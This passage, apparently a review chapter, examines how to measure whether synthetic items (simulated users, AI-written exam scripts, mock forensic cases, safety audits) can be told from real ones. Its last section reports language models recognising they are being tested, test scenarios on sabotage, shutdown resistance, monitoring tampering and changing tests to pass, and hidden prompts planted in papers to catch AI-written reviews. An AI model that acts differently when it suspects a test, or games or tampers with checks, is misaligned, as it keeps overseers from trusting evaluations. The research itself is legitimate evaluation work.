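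The sample is too small to show that people can't spot the simulator. The percentages are consistent with 32 judgments of real transcripts and 32 of PersonaForge's. Those counts would give a d′ of about 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. At the upper end, judges shown one real and one simulated transcript would pick out the simulated one about 70% of the time. The simulator's ratings were also lower than the real users' on all five qualities, which may reflect a small difference that didn't show up in the yes-or-no answers.

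The data in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) come closer to what the theorem requires, because the same judge rated real and synthetic messages separately. The researchers hid the user's last message in real chatbot conversations and had GPT-5 write a replacement. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, scored each message from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information it gave away at once. Over 998 pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 and the replacements 2.94, a gap of 1.13.

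The real message had the higher score in 63.2% of pairs, the lower score in 11.8% and the same score in 24.9%. Counting each tie as half predicts an accuracy of about 76%, or a d′ of about 1. This prediction is for pairs from the same conversation, since Jeong and colleagues didn't compare every real message with every replacement. They report that the judge preferred the synthetic message in only 12% of pairs. Because a quarter of the pairs were ties, this doesn't mean the judge was 88% accurate, though a reader could easily take it that way.

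### Different raters, different scales

Jeong and colleagues also compared their language-model judge with 30 people. They used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, to vary how user-like a simulator's messages were. Six people rated each of 200 messages on the same scales as the judge.

| Messages | Informality, people | Informality, model | Brevity, people | Brevity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
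| No steering | 2.18 | 1.02 | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| Strongest steering | 3.32 | 1.50 | 4.15 | 4.18 |

People and the model ranked the messages similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.80. But the model's informality scores stayed near the bottom of the scale, while people's went above the midpoint. If people had rated one simulator and the model another, the difference between the raters could have been mistaken for a difference between the simulators.

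Calculating the area separately for each rater removes much of this problem, because the area depends only on the order of the ratings. A judge who gives 1 and 2 where another gives 3 and 5 has the same area. But clustered ratings still lose information. The model gave nearly all the unsteered messages the lowest possible score for informality, so those scores can't show which messages were slightly more casual.

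Suppose the judge in the earlier example of 200 chats stops distinguishing among ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and between 4 and 5. The area falls from 70% to 65%. If the judge gives a 1 to the worst chats and a 4 to all the rest, the area is only 57.5%. The area is lower even though the fakes haven't improved, and the judge might still do well when comparing chats in pairs.

### High quality can give a fake away

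*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that imitate particular people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored replies on how specifically they engaged with the conversation and how well they fitted the user's history. In chats with AI assistants, replies by Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, scored higher than the real users' replies. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each simulated reply with the real one and rated which was more likely to be the user's, Qwen3.5-397B did little better than the much smaller model that Wang and colleagues had started from. Qwen3.5-397B's replies tended to be wordy and full of qualifications.

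An evaluator who treated the specificity scores as realism ratings would get an area below 50% and might report hyperrealism. The same mistake could happen with the support chats that Veyret and colleagues studied, because the simulated customers were more coherent than the real ones.

A rating of one human-like quality can also keep rising after the text has stopped becoming more realistic. When Jeong and colleagues increased the steering beyond the range in the table, the simulator wrote extremely short messages that mostly repeated the task description. In one set of tests, the share of the message that matched the description rose from 63% to 71%, yet the average score for user-like style rose from 3.39 to 3.65 because the judge gave short messages higher scores.

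### One flaw among many good qualities

Even a judge who rates realism itself may average over many features of a chat, while somebody looking for a fake can rely on one. Suppose a chat has ten independent features, such as spelling, tone and message length. Synthetic chats match real ones on nine, but their average message length is three standard deviations too high. If the judge weighs all ten equally, the difference in the overall impression is

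d′ = 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95

and the ratings predict 75% correct in pairs. A judge who knows to check the length has a d′ of 3 and should be right 98% of the time. The two judges may give the same chat quite different ratings without either making a mistake, because one is rating the whole conversation and the other is looking for evidence.

Differences of this kind are common. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and a grammar checker found errors in its text at less than a quarter of the rate for real users. GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words when given a detailed character to play. A judge could notice such a difference in length without assessing the quality of the writing.

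UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came much closer, with 90 words per conversation and a similar error rate. But its vocabulary was far more repetitive. Its diversity score was 21.4, compared with 59.0 for real users. Liu and colleagues calculated this score over all messages together, so a rater who saw one conversation at a time might not notice the repetition. They argue that judging conversations individually measures realism only coarsely and can miss such patterns, just as a lineup can miss a generator's failure to write about bills.

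### Training a simulator to please the judge

If a rating measured detectability well, training a simulator to raise its rating should make it harder to detect. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* with two kinds of language-model judge. One rated each simulated conversation from 1 to 5 for naturalness. The other did a pair test with a simulated conversation and the corresponding real one.

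The researchers then tested the trained simulators with three detection programs. A conversation passed if at least one program scored it 0.5 or higher for being human.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 14.0% |
| Judge's choice in a pair | 24.5% |
| No such reward | 42.0% |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Training with either judge made the simulator easier to detect than leaving naturalness out of the training. Having the judge pick from pairs instead of giving ratings solved only a small part of the problem. A detector trained once and never updated did worst, with a pass rate of 11.3%. Gul and colleagues found that the simulator had settled on a narrow range of lengths that fooled this detector. Any fixed score seems to become a poor measure of realism once a simulator has learned to maximise it.

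At least one program could still detect the best simulator in the table. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector on each simulator's output, and this detector gave the best simulator's output an average 9.4% probability of being human, down from 25.3% before the reward-based training. The same training made the output harder for the commercial detector Pangram to identify, so a single realism score for this simulator would be misleading.

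### What ratings add

A lineup shows whether judges can find a fake but not how close a detectable fake came to passing as real. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, the judge picked out the conversations of two simulators, HumanLM-8B and Sotopia-7B, every time. HumanLM-8B scored higher on writing style (3.15 against 2.78), while Sotopia-7B scored slightly higher on interaction style (3.04 against 2.92). A developer could use those ratings to decide what to improve first, even though the detection scores are identical.

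Ratings on several qualities also suggest why judges reject an item. When Lv and colleagues removed parts of the instructions that gave their simulated users a character, the share that judges called human fell from 72% to 66%, probably a difference of only two judgments out of 32. The naturalness rating fell by about half a point, from 3.88 to between 3.31 and 3.38. They don't report how much individual ratings varied, so the ratings may not have detected the change more reliably than the judgments of who was human.

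In theory, a rating also gives more information per chat. For a subtle fake, a yes-or-no answer keeps about 64% of the information in a judge's impression, while five well-spaced ratings keep about 92%. A judge would therefore need to rate about 110 chats to measure d′ with a standard error of 0.2, compared with 158 read in pairs. But if a judge uses the scale inconsistently, with standards that shift from chat to chat by more than about two-thirds of a standard deviation, pairs are more efficient.

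Wang and colleagues combined the two methods. Their judge saw a real and a generated reply together and rated which was more likely to be the real user's, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 7 meant the generated one. The judge could express degrees of confidence, and if it became harsher overall, that would affect both replies. Wang and colleagues used these ratings to train their simulator, but gave no extra reward for scores above 5, because in early experiments the simulator had learned to write replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

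In an ordinary pair test afterward, people mistook the trained simulator for the real user 57% of the time in chats with AI assistants (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%) and 50% of the time on Reddit. The chat result is mild hyperrealism despite the cap. A simulator trained to match the content of the real reply reached 50% in chats and 52% on Reddit.

Ratings also let an evaluator score a new chat without assembling new fillers, as Kissane and colleagues do with their 0-to-10 scores for audit transcripts. The evaluator still needs a common reference to compare scores from different days, because a run of excellent fakes can make judges harsher towards everything. Each session could include the same 20 real chats, provided the judges are new or don't remember them. If those chats average 4.1 in March and 3.6 in June, a synthetic chat that scores 3.6 in June has done about as well as one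 that scored 4.1 in March.

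## What happens when the judges do not know a synthetic item is there?

In most of the experiments so far, the judges knew they were looking for fakes, but in covert embedding they don't know a synthetic item is there. For example, the telecommunications company's quality reviewers read their daily queue to check that staff were polite and solved customers' problems, and the evaluator waits to see whether anyone mentions the synthetic chat hidden in it.

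A reviewer who doesn't know that a chat is synthetic will report it only if they wonder whether it is real, find something in it that supports the suspicion, and think it worth reporting. A lineup tests only the ability to find the evidence, because reviewers already know that one chat is synthetic and have to give an answer.

### AI-written answers in a real examination

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tried this at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They had GPT-4 answer five take-home online psychology exams. They submitted 63 AI-written scripts through accounts for 33 invented students, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students, so about one script in 20 was synthetic. They removed any reference lists and lightly formatted the essays, but did not otherwise change GPT-4's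 wording.

The markers knew nothing about the study. They had the usual guidance on misconduct, which was to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited sources that didn't support the claims. ChatGPT was in the news every day, though, and some markers had it answer the exam questions so they could compare its answers with scripts they suspected.

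Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. With so few scripts, the true rate could be from about 2% to 15%. The markers flagged only sets of short answers and none of the 17 essays, but that pattern would occur by chance about 27% of the time. On average, the AI scripts were graded about half a degree class higher than the students' scripts.

The experiment shows that AI-written answers could get through this exam system almost unchallenged. It leaves open whether markers could tell them from students' work, because Scarfe and colleagues don't report how often markers flagged real scripts. If markers flagged 72 of the 1,134, the rate was the same as for the fakes and d′ was zero. If they flagged 11, d′ was about 0.8. If they flagged one, d′ was about 1.6, and those markers should pick out the AI script 87% of the time when shown one AI script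 and one real one.

Even that figure would be hard to interpret, since some of the real students had probably used AI too. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that markers graded AI-assisted answers from these students without noticing. A marker who correctly flagged one would seem to have raised a false alarm. Anyone who hides a synthetic item among recent essays or reviews has this problem, because some of the supposedly real items may be synthetic too.

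Markers may also have kept doubts to themselves. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* suggests that academics hesitate to flag suspicious work partly because they can't easily verify that AI wrote it. A marker who thinks a script is probably synthetic may still say nothing rather than accuse a student without proof. This is response bias, and an evaluator could roughly estimate its size by asking markers afterwards whether they had suspected any script.

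A more recent study, *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health* (Wani, Liem and colleagues, 2026), was less covert. It mixed 18 pieces of work by ChatGPT with 15 by past students. The markers had agreed to take part in research and were grading outside the normal exam process, but they didn't know where each piece came from. The study compared marks rather than detection rates. ChatGPT averaged 69% on reflective assignments, 42% on database programming and 7% on scenario-based clinical coding.

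Wani and colleagues also decided against generating several answers from the same prompt, because the answers were so alike that a marker who read them together could have guessed where they came from. A reviewer who reads several chats from a single generator could likewise guess their source, even if each chat is convincing by itself.

### AI-written papers in peer review

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes a similar test on scientists. The company's system, The AI Scientist-v2, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote papers on the results. Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

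One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each AI paper had the same chance as a typical submission, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one of the three succeeded. The result is therefore compatible with the AI papers being as good as the average submission or much weaker. The researchers had also picked the three from a larger number that the system produced.

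A more basic problem with the experiment as a test of realism is that the reviewers were scoring scientific merit. A reviewer could have been certain that a machine wrote the paper and still given it a 7. Another might have marked down a human author's paper after mistaking it for one of the three machine-written ones. To measure detection, the organisers would have had to ask every reviewer to guess whether a human or a machine wrote the paper, for all 43 papers.

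Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that another company, Intology, said its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language technology, although people checked the results and dealt with the reviewers. The Autoscience Institute said that ICLR workshops had accepted its system's papers before Sakana AI's. In these cases too, acceptance alone doesn't show whether the reviewers suspected that an AI had written the papers.

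### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Many airports routinely test their security screeners with fake threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener detects it. Screeners know that the system is running but not which bags it has altered. They are told how they did. Under EU rules, those whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

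Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cited rates of 80% to 90% from earlier work. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the altered images, and 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

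Screeners can spot a projected bomb by noticing that it is floating, which a real bomb would not do, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, and cite evidence that those who do well on projected threats also do well on the announced certification test. The hidden and announced tests therefore seem to rank screeners similarly.

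Its advantage is that it collects a lot of information during real shifts. Each stored threat in the study appeared an average of about 376 times over a year, enough to show which weapons screeners tend to miss at work. An announced test long enough to show this would take screeners away from the checkpoint.

### Mock evidence in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began adding disguised tests in 2015. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence with a known answer, pack it the way the police do and submit it under a real officer's name. A mock drunk-driving case, for example, contains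 blood with a known concentration of alcohol. By 2018 the centre aimed for mock cases to equal about 5% of its casework.

Analysts completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 of them (6%) as tests. Many of the clues had nothing to do with the evidence, such as handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer's and several blood kits with consecutive case numbers. Another clue was a crowbar with fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it before.

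The analysts knew about the programme and had a reason to be suspicious, since the centre gave them a gift card for each mock case they identified and fined them only $1 for a wrong guess. If the card was worth $10, a guess would pay off on average whenever the chance of a test was better than 1 in 11. One case in 20 was a test, so almost any oddity would have justified a guess. At Reading, by contrast, a wrong guess could have put an innocent student through a misconduct case. Both experiments had a detection rate of 6%, but that rate is stronger evidence of realism in Houston because guessing cost so little there. Hundl and colleagues don't report how often analysts wrongly flagged real cases, so d′ is unknown here as well.

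All 901 results were satisfactory, so the hidden tests exposed no errors in the analysis itself, but they did expose faults in the surrounding procedures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work and went ahead with a drug test that made the fingerprint work impossible. An announced test that skips the usual forms and packaging would not have revealed this. Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones, both by missing things and by reporting things that weren't there.

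*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports later results from the same centre, covering 51 mock cases with bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of comparisons (31% of pairs from the same gun and 74% of pairs from different guns). Announced tests give little idea of how often this happens, because they mostly use items with a clear answer. The hidden tests also included deliberately difficult items, so secrecy isn't the only reason for the difference.

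### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss something that seldom appears. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first studied this prevalence effect in visual search in 2005. When they cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers watching for hazards.

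Real targets can be rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, whereas half the trials in a typical laboratory search contain a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say the rate is also well below 1% in airport baggage checks.

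The usual explanation is a shift in response bias. People who rarely find a target come to expect none, and demand stronger evidence before they report one. On the bell-curve model, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that the cut-off moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. If only the cut-off changed, people should also raise fewer false alarms.

Wolfe and colleagues' tests of seven remedies support this account. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they tried measures such as having two people search together or forcing searchers to slow down, but only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower cut-off would.

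Threat image projection works partly on the same principle, by making weapons seem more common than they are. But this kind of remedy isn't always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, for example, found that adding images with known targets did not give higher sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

Bias may not be the whole explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that attention drifts when targets are rare. A reviewer whose mind has wandered takes in less of the chat, so d′ itself would fall. Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious would not fully correct this.

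These experiments mostly used pictures, and the results could be different for chats. Still, a detection rate measured with one fake in every five chats may not apply when there is one in 1,000. The difference in detection rates probably depends on how common the reviewers think fakes are, which they can judge only if they notice some or somebody tells them.

### One fake in 100

Rarity also lowers the chance that a flagged chat is synthetic. Suppose one chat in 100 is synthetic, and a reviewer flags 90% of the synthetic chats and 10% of the real ones. This reviewer has a d′ of about 2.6, better than nearly all the untrained judges in earlier sections. Out of 10,000 chats, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 990 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged chats are synthetic.

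A company that investigated every flag would waste most of its effort, and the reviewer would soon learn to flag chats more cautiously. The table shows what happens if the reviewer raises the cut-off for flagging but stays equally good at telling the chats apart.

| Reviewer's cut-off | Fakes flagged, of 100 | Real chats flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 990 | 8% |
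| Stricter | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Fewest errors in all | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by missing 70% of the fakes. The prevalence effect can therefore be a sensible response to rarity if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as when looking for a bomb or a tumour.

In a lineup of six, the same reviewer should pick the synthetic chat about 88% of the time, whereas only one in 12 accusations was correct when the reviewer used the neutral cut-off on the queue. Fakes now make up a sixth of the chats, and the reviewer knows that there is exactly one. A lineup of 100 chats with one fake shows how much the knowledge alone contributes, because fakes are as rare there as in the queue. The reviewer should find the fake about 52% of the time, which is close to the result at the stricter cut-off in the table,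 where the reviewer catches half the fakes and half the flags are right.

Much of the lineup's advantage over the queue therefore comes from making fakes common. Knowing that there is exactly one fake mainly saves the reviewer from working out how strict to be. An evaluator who reports an 88% success rate from lineups of six shouldn't suggest that reviewers would catch 88% of fakes in the queue, or that 88% of the items they flagged would be fake.

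### Too few fakes and too few false alarms

Covert tests are slow because the fakes have to stay rare. To measure a detection rate of about 6% to within three percentage points, an evaluator needs about 240 synthetic chats. If one chat in 100 is synthetic, the test requires 24,000 chats, and a single reviewer reading 50 a day would need almost two years to finish. The evaluator can divide the fakes among many reviewers, but then learns little about each reviewer.

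Adding more fakes also makes them easier to notice. In Houston, two analysts who sat near each other received samples of the same mock drug at the same time and saw that their results were almost identical. The centre now avoids giving such cases to analysts who sit close together. A reviewer who has caught one synthetic chat is likely to look harder at the next, so the later results no longer show how an unsuspecting reviewer performs.

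False alarms are even harder to count, since nobody normally records doubts about genuine work. The evaluator has to store reviewers' comments on every chat and search for the same kinds of remark in real and synthetic chats. Scarfe and colleagues counted any flag for poor practice as a detection, even if the marker didn't mention AI. This can inflate the markers' detection rate, so it is even more important to know how often real students were flagged, since some of them will have been flagged for ordinary plagiarism.

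Inserting some real chats by the same route as the synthetic ones would also help. An evaluator could take 100 genuine chats from another office, give them new case numbers and add them to the queue with 100 fakes. If reviewers query both kinds equally often, they are probably reacting to the case numbers or another trace of the insertion. In Houston, the neat handwriting would have made a genuine blood sample just as easy to spot if it had been inserted the same way.

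### Testing people without asking them

The argument for secrecy is that people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Asking them to consent to a particular hidden item would reveal it. Supporters can also point out that the people affected benefit from the results. Students lose if others can cheat unnoticed, and Hundl and colleagues note that Houston's analysts can cite their record on mock cases when they testify in court.

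However, hidden tests use people's time without their agreement, can make them feel like suspects, and can harm others. In 2026, the organisers of the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. People wouldn't normally see the text, but a language model that read the file would add telltale phrases to its review. This tested the reviewers' honesty rather than a synthetic item, but it raised the same objections.

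The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer as saying that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Auer found hidden text in a NeurIPS paper, assumed that its authors were trying to cheat, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it.

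Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a chatbot. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers detected 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers as a result. A test with penalties of that size needs a very low false-alarm rate and a way to appeal. A researcher who only wants to know how realistic chats are has no reason to penalise anyone.

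The studies of synthetic work took different precautions. Sakana AI had permission from the conference and the workshop, approval from a university ethics board, and an agreement to withdraw the papers whatever the reviewers decided. At Reading, the head of the ethics committee classed the study as quality assurance that didn't need a research ethics application. The researchers instead got approval from senior staff, paid for extra marking, and invited the markers to meetings afterwards. They report that the response at these meetings was very supportive, but the head of school chaired them, so people who resented the study may have been less inclined to say so.

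Mock items also have to stay out of real decisions. Houston enters its volunteers' fingerprints under false names, and only in a local database. It limits those mock cases to property and other non-violent crimes so that nobody searches for the prints in state or national records. With support chats, the evaluator would need to remove the fakes before the company used the queue to judge its staff or plan its services.

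As a compromise, the company could tell reviewers that it sometimes adds synthetic chats, without saying when. If it plans to use synthetic items permanently, as airports and the Houston laboratory do, the warning doesn't spoil the measurement, because reviewers will be just as alert after the test as during it. But even a vague warning changes the result if the company wants to know whether unwarned reviewers would notice a fake. In that case, it has to run the test without warning and explain it afterwards. It should also let reviewers withdraw their results, and it should not show individual scores to their managers.

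## How do language-model judges behave when the design changes?

A quality reviewer who suspects a chat is synthetic can report it or say nothing, but an AI model that suspects its user is synthetic can also change its own behaviour. To test a model's safety, developers simulate situations in which it could sabotage a project or resist a shutdown, rather than wait for real ones. If the model realises that the situation isn't real, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

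Language models often infer that they are being tested, even when testers don't tell them. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 interrupted one test with the words "I think you're testing me". Similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use fairly well, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found an early version working out what "the grader" would check in tasks that didn't mention one. The clues included very wordy instructions and a bare computer with only one usable program.

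Researchers show models transcripts of tests and of real use, and ask them to identify which are which. The task is much like telling synthetic support chats from real ones, except that the judge is a language model.

### Simulated work and real work

Most of these studies use Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the contents of files and the output of programs. Another model, the target, tries to do the work. The resulting synthetic transcript is called an audit.

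Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute took transcripts of the institute's real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor then simulated a new session on the same task. When shown a real and a simulated session together, the best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, and most of the others were right less than half the time. The best model's score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43, so it should find the simulated session in about 27% of lineups of six, compared with 17% by guessing.

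The result was similar for single transcripts. When the researchers asked models whether a session they had just been through was a test, the models answered yes about as often for real sessions as for simulated ones.

The scores below 50% may come from judges rating their own style as more natural. The assistant was always Sonnet 4.5 in the real sessions, but in the simulated ones it was whichever model was judging, so a judge with this preference would tend to mistake the simulated session for the real one.

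The models did much better when the scenario gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a program whose output makes no sense, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains why testers can fix only the first. Auditors can stop contradicting themselves, but they can't test how a model handles unusual authority without giving it that authority.

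### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues turned the pair test into a score for individual transcripts. They pair one audit with each of 25 to 30 real transcripts and ask a judge to rank the two by realism. The audit's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks it as more realistic.

The main experiment tested whether the target, told to fix a program without changing its tests, would cheat by changing a test that no correct program could pass. Ordinary audits had an average win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The accuracy of the judge, Sonnet 4.5, therefore fell from 95% to 67%, and its d′ from about 2.4 to 0.6.

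The target cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, so there is no sign that the less realistic ones were misleading for this model and this kind of cheating.

The same resources had little effect on the win rate of a scenario in which the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it. The rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the resources then raised it to 19.3%.

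Kissane and colleagues prefer the win rate to a realism rating partly because it is smoother. Their 0-to-10 ratings bunched at a few values, with large jumps between them, while the win rates varied more continuously. Part of this difference arises because a win rate over 25 pairs averages 25 judgments and can take 26 values. An average of 25 ratings would also be smoother than one rating, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of judgments.

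Even so, comparing answers in pairs can reveal differences that ratings miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. GPT-5 then directly compared the answers in 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference standard rated one answer higher. It chose a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

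Judges forced to choose also pick a winner when the options are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored competing sets of answers, and the average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, which was not significant. When comparing answers in pairs, the models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. Win rates could therefore look smooth partly because they average over noise.

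### Newer models detect more

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured win rates for newer models on 149 scenarios. They compared each audit with 20 real Claude Code sessions and 20 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They balanced the order. The judge was always another copy of the model under test. To make audits more realistic, a further copy criticised each of the auditor's actions, and the auditor revised them. The d′ values below come from the pair formula.

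| Model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, revised audits | d′, ordinary | d′, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Improvements look small when win rates are near zero. GPT-5.5's win rate rose by five points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by nine, but d′ fell about twice as much for GPT-5.5. That estimate is rough, because a win rate reported as 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

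Using the tested model as the judge makes sense because that model's suspicion could spoil the test. But a difference between two rows may then come from the audits or from the judges' ability. When Ahlqvist and colleagues swapped GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as judges on a set of coding audits, the methods that had raised the win rate still raised it, though the rates changed.

Audits that were indistinguishable from real transcripts would have a win rate of 50%, so a rise above that is a move away from the ideal. In a related experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ranked ordinary audits above real transcripts 66% of the time and revised audits above them 83% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues count this increase as a gain in realism, but a win rate of 83% (a d′ of about −1.3) means that the judge can separate the two kinds rather well and labels them the wrong way round. This is hyperrealism,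 and a judge corrected for this error could use the same differences to identify the audits.

The researchers also simulated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, much as Souly and colleagues had done. Even with the better of two methods for improving realism, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 correctly identified the real session in more than 80% of pairs, compared with 62% for the best model in the earlier study. The models were newer and the simulator was different, so it isn't clear which accounts for the change.

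Ahlqvist and colleagues then compared each simulated session with all 50 real ones, not just the one on the same task. For ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6's win rate in this comparison was 31.3%. Its rate on matched tasks must have been below 9%, since a later improvement raised it by at least 11 points and still left it under 20%. The gap was smaller for Opus 4.7, which had a win rate of 21.8% against any session and 15% against the matched one.

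The fake was apparently easier to spot when the real and simulated sessions had the same task, just as it was for Mai and colleagues' listeners when the real and fake clips had the same sentence. A lineup would probably lose much of that benefit here too, because each simulated session has only one real counterpart.

### What changes when the transcripts swap places

Menon tested how much the win rate depends on presentation order, using ten audits and ten technical conversations from WildChat. The audits came from two scenarios, one about resisting shutdown and one about tampering with monitoring. Each judge compared every audit with every real conversation in both orders, three times per order.

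Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both tended to judge an audit more realistic when it came second. Moving an audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. The shift for Sonnet 4.5 is larger than the 28-point improvement that Kissane and colleagues got from real resources with the same judge. An evaluator who always put the new audits second could measure a similar improvement even if they were no better than the old ones.

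Sonnet 4.5's reasoning as a judge changed along with its verdict. It wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when that audit came first, but described the same audit as genuine research work with standard engineering practices when it came second.

Balancing the order stops this preference from favouring one side. Suppose an audit wins 17% of the time in first place and 53% in second, an average of 35%. The two-position correction described earlier gives a d′ of 0.62, and a judge with that sensitivity and no preference would produce a win rate of 33%. The average is therefore nearly right in this example, despite the large effect of order. But it doesn't show how often individual verdicts change with the order. The audit can win in both orders for at most 17% of pairs, because it wins only 17% of the time in first place.

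Other language-model judges also change their answers when the order of the items changes. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. They contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. A judge guessing at random would do this half the time, so a high rate can come from guessing as well as from a preference for one position. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that judges are most inconsistent when the two items are close in quality. Realistic audits compare items that are close in quality, so position should matter more as the fakes improve.

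The direction of position bias also varies. Earlier studies of answer quality mostly found that judges preferred the first item, whereas Menon's judges favoured the second. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for position, and have to run both orders with the judge they are using.

Ordering can also affect ratings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored answers against a rubric, and an ordering choice that should have made no difference changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that placing the system prompt before or after the conversation in a transcript also changed win rates, especially for Opus 4.7.

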